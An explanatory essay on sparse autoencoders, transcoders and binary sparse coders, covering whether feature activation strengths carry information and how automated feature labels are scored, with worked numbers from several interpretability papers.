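To encode a vector x, such as the residual stream at one token, an SAE computes a strength fᵢ for each feature i. It then rebuilds x by adding up the features' output directions, each multiplied by its strength:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is feature i's encoder direction, dᵢ is its output direction, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 1 million to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

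Other SAEs choose which features are active by a different rule. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it, sets a strength to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above. Both rules are forms of thresholding, and neither limits large strengths. So if a feature's strength levels off as a passage gains signs of Python, the cause is either in the model or in other SAE features that take over part of the signal.

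A *transcoder* uses the same two formulas as an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it describes what the layer computes rather than what a single vector contains. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced it as a wider, sparser stand-in for the MLP. A *skip-transcoder* adds a linear path from input to output, so the features only have to account for the part of the output that this path misses.

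### Why weak activations are hard to label

Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text that activated a feature matched the feature's label, for about 1,000 activations of each of four features. The strongest activations matched well, and weaker ones matched less well. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature's activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. They also suggest that weak activations could come from interference, flaws in the SAE or a slightly wrong label. If weak activations come from interference, they are errors, and removing them makes a yes-or-no label more accurate. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding weak activations to zero could improve the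 match between a feature and its label without adding much reconstruction error. But if weak activations represent low confidence, removing them discards information that the model may use.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in the language model SmolLM2-135M. The strongest 70% of its activations occur inside Python docstrings, the text that documents a function. The weakest 30% occur in many contexts unrelated to code, so the label "Python docstrings" could be wrong for up to 30% of the activations. If the average strength rises in equal steps from 1 in the weakest tenth to 10 in the strongest, the weakest 30% make up only 11% of the total strength.

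The exact strength of clearly active features may also carry information. Suppose an SAE has 30,000 features, of which 32 are active on each token. The choice of active features can carry at most 358 bits. If each active feature can also take 16 distinguishable strengths, these carry up to another 128 bits, about a quarter of the total, which yes-or-no labels would miss. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features to analyse collections of text, leaves out the strengths by default because their meaning is not yet well understood.

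### Scoring whether a feature is active or how strongly

Researchers usually score labels automatically. One language model writes a label from examples, and another uses the label to predict the feature's activations on new text. In *simulation*, the older method, the second model predicts the activation strength at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

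*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper yes-or-no tests. In *detection*, a judge model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the feature is active on highlighted tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, these tests cost about $600 to $700 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for simulation. Fuzzing scores also had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

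Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. Because each feature is rare, they say, one could capture most of its variance by predicting its average active strength whenever it is on, and zero otherwise. Whether this is true depends on how much the active strengths vary. If they have mean m and standard deviation s, such a prediction captures this share of a rare feature's variance:

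1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

The share is 80% if s is half of m, but only 50% if the two are equal. Even at 80%, the missing 20% could contain the entire difference between passages with 12 cues and those with 60. Detection and fuzzing don't measure that difference, because they depend only on whether the strength is above zero. A saturating feature and a graded one that are active on the same tokens would get the same score.

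The examples used to write the label also matter. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, the labels were specific but often failed on weaker ones. Labels based on the whole range of strengths covered more cases but were sometimes too broad. Both kinds of label were less accurate on the weakest activations.

### Forcing every strength to 0 or 1

Quirke and colleagues tried to solve the problem by giving all active features the same strength. Their binary SAEs and transcoders keep the k largest strengths on each token, replace each positive value with 1, and set everything else to 0. A feature then adds either its whole output direction or nothing.

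When OpenAI's researchers binarised a sparse model's own nodes, they sharpened the step gradually so that training had a gradient to use. Quirke and colleagues instead used the full step from the start to compute the output, and the gradient of a sigmoid to update the weights. They found training more stable when they divided the sigmoid's input by a temperature of 2. At a pre-activation of 5, this raises the gradient from 0.007 to 0.035, so features far from the step's threshold still receive a useful gradient.

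Quirke and colleagues trained most of their coders on SmolLM2-135M, with k from 16 to 128 and three random seeds for each setting. To compare labels, they sampled 100 features from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 wrote a label for each feature, then classified 50 passages that activated it and 50 random passages that didn't.

Binary skip-transcoders matched or beat ordinary ones on fuzzing at every layer and every k. But they reconstructed the activations less accurately, and inserting them into the model raised its loss more.

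The binary transcoders also contained features that were active far more often. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature fired on over half of all tokens, while no feature of the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%. Llama usually couldn't write accurate labels for these frequent features. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature's score by how often it fires, the binary transcoders lost their advantage and scored slightly below the ordinary ones.

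Weighting features by how often they fire can change the average F1 a lot, because it counts each activation equally rather than each feature. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have an F1 of 0.9, and one feature fires on 50% of tokens and has an F1 of 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57.

The larger SmolLM2-1.7B gave a different result:

| F1 score in SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Ordinary |
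|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Here the binary transcoder stayed ahead after weighting, so the negative result may not hold in larger models. But this is a single run with one seed and could be a fluke. The ordinary transcoder's detection scores are also oddly low, about what answering "yes" every time would give.

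The quality of a feature's label is a weak guide to the feature's importance. Quirke and colleagues grouped the features of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score, a measure of label quality, with about the same number of activations in each group. They then set one group at a time to zero. Nearly all the groups had about the same effect on the model's loss, but two groups with very high scores had a larger effect.

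### The sparse-probing results

Quirke and colleagues also ran sparse probing on the features of their skip-transcoders, before and after *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training that brought the model's predictions with the transcoder inserted closer to its normal predictions. The scores for SmolLM2-135M were:

| Layer | Ordinary | Binary | Ordinary, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
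| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Binary transcoders already scored higher on average than non-binary ones before fine-tuning (69.0 against 67.3), and fine-tuning changed little. Both before and after, they were worse only at layer 0 and better at the other three layers. These scores don't support the statement in the paper's text that binary transcoders did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. The differences at single layers are uncertain, since there were three seeds and standard errors of up to 3.5 points. Still, the results suggest that discarding activation strengths doesn't generally make concepts harder to detect.

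### Are some features truly graded?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once stored in weak activations moved into the new high-frequency features. If so, *polysemanticity*, the tendency of one unit to respond to unrelated things, may be impossible to eliminate, because removing it in one place makes it reappear in another. They say they can't prove this.

Their results also fit a simpler explanation: some of the model's quantities are graded, and a binary coder has to split each one across several on-off features. Three such features can encode eight levels of a quantity as binary digits. If the levels are equally common, each feature fires on half of all tokens. The feature for the last digit is on at levels 1, 3, 5 and 7 and off at 0, 2, 4 and 6. No ordinary label would fit that pattern, so the feature would look polysemantic even though the quantity is simple.

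Models do have graded quantities that are relevant on nearly every token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others tracked the uncertainty of the model's next prediction. Many came in pairs with opposite directions, as expected if each pair covered the two sides of a single scale. When the researchers removed these features' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no high-frequency features.

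This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because Quirke and colleagues did not test whether their frequent features track position or uncertainty. The ordinary transcoder for the same layer had no features active more than 10% of the time, so if it represented either quantity, it did so in another way.

Some concepts have more structure than a single scale. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B arranges ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week along smooth curves or surfaces. When they gradually moved an activation between the centres of the "Wednesday" and "Thursday" examples, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model uses the intermediate positions.

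SAEs often cover such a curve with features that each respond to a small part of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that, for points on a circle, an SAE can slightly lower its training loss by using more features, each covering a shorter arc. A feature that fires only for temperatures between 15 and 20 degrees would look like an on-off feature even though it covers only part of a graded property. An on-off SAE feature is therefore not enough to show that the model represents the property as yes-or-no.

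### Penalising entropy instead of counting features

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried a different way to avoid frequent features. Their autoencoder also outputs 0 or 1 for each feature and also uses the slope of a sigmoid during training. Instead of limiting the number of active features on each token, it adds a penalty based on a batch of 512 activations. If a feature is active on a share p of the batch, it adds

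−p log₂ p

to the entropy part of the penalty. This is 0.5 for a feature active half the time and 0.07 for one active 1% of the time. A further term penalises features that tend to switch on and off together.

In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, this autoencoder had 5,464 features that were active often enough to evaluate, compared with 3,417 for a TopK SAE. Most of them fired rarely. Their average label score was lower than the TopK SAE's, at 0.36 against 0.44. Cho and colleagues attribute this to complex features that are hard to describe, and note that their method scores best if they drop some of the low-scoring features. But dropping low scorers would raise any method's average. In layer 5, though, the TopK SAE had more active features than this autoencoder.

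The label score is more lenient than fuzzing or detection. A language model describes what a feature's activating tokens have in common, and the score is the share of other activating tokens that fit the description. Since the test includes no inactive examples, a description as broad as "words" could score well.

The entropy penalty may not solve the problem of graded quantities either. For the eight-level quantity, three binary digits add 1.5 to the penalty, while eight separate features that each fire at one level add 3.0. The penalty therefore favours the digits, although the separate features would be easier to label.

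Cho and colleagues also tested a version that combines groups of bits into single numbers before reconstructing the activation. Using four bits per number instead of one lowered the reconstruction error by 40% and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. They suggest that the ordinary version splits continuous attributes, such as colour, into several binary features. The comparison isn't a clean test of this, because the four-bit version also had four times as many bits in total.

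### Studying neurons directly

A researcher interested in saturation may not need an SAE. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of neurons for singular and plural verbs that was about as small as a circuit built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, after the neurons' contributions had been added together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

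A better attribution method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap. It computes a single gradient while holding constant the attention weights, the RMSNorm divisor and the sigmoid part of SiLU. This helps with some plateaus. For example, if an averaging head attends equally to twelve `yield` tokens and the start token, each `yield` gets credit of 1/13, and the total of 0.92 matches the head's output. But RelP would still give almost no credit to evidence that passes through two cancelling neurons, because their slopes cancel too.

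Arora and colleagues also scaled the activation of a single neuron that helps the model name state capitals, using multipliers from 0 to 2, and recorded the probability of each answer. In most examples, scaling the neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state. The same procedure would suit a Python neuron.

Other studies disagree about how interpretable neurons are. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of their SAE features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. When Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token, neurons still scored well below SAE features. By contrast, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the gap is small.

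*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* helps to reconcile these findings. In the late layers of most models it examined, transcoder features that closely match a single neuron account for about half of all feature activations or more. Such matches are much rarer in early layers. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when only their strongest activations are considered, but harder when weaker ones are included. Transcoders have a clear advantage for very specific properties. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

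Neurons are therefore a reasonable place to look for saturation in broad properties such as language or code, especially in later layers. A transcoder can hide the lower part of the response curve. In Gemma 3 4B, features that match a neuron typically fire only a third as often as the neuron itself, so they could miss its weak response to the first few cues. A binary coder removes the rest of the curve, because it replaces strengths of 0.6 and 60 with the same value.

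An SAE is still useful when several neurons produce the ceiling together, as the two cancelling neurons do. An SAE trained on the residual stream after that layer could learn their shared output direction as a feature, and the feature's strength would level off. Comparing the feature with the neurons that write to it would help identify the source of the ceiling.

### When a yes-or-no label is enough

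A yes-or-no label is adequate if it fits weak activations about as well as strong ones and if differences in strength don't matter for the label's intended use. One can test the fit by ranking the activations by strength and computing the label's accuracy for each tenth. If accuracy drops only in the lowest tenths, as with the docstring feature, the label should include a threshold, such as "Python docstrings, when the strength is above 2".

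The inactive examples should include hard negatives, as in a search for neurons. Quirke and colleagues used only random inactive examples. Their label for one binary feature, "the verb 'search' or its variants", got perfect scores, although the feature stayed off on several uses of such words. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar output direction fires. These passages also help reveal tiling. If neighbouring features cover 10 to 15 degrees and 20 to 25 degrees, the label should name the range and the scale.

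A separate check tests whether activation strength carries information among active examples. *SAGE* (2025) uses a language model to predict strengths from 0 to 10 on passages with high, medium and low activation. Leaving out the inactive tokens would show whether the label helps predict strength, not just whether the feature is on. If text with stronger activations reliably contains more signs of Python, the label should include this. If it covers a different topic, as with the category ranges in Llama, the feature needs more than one label.

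How precise the label must be also depends on its use. "On" or "off" may be enough for finding documents that contain Python, even if the model responds to the feature's exact strength. Steering requires more precision. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge, which the label alone would not have predicted.
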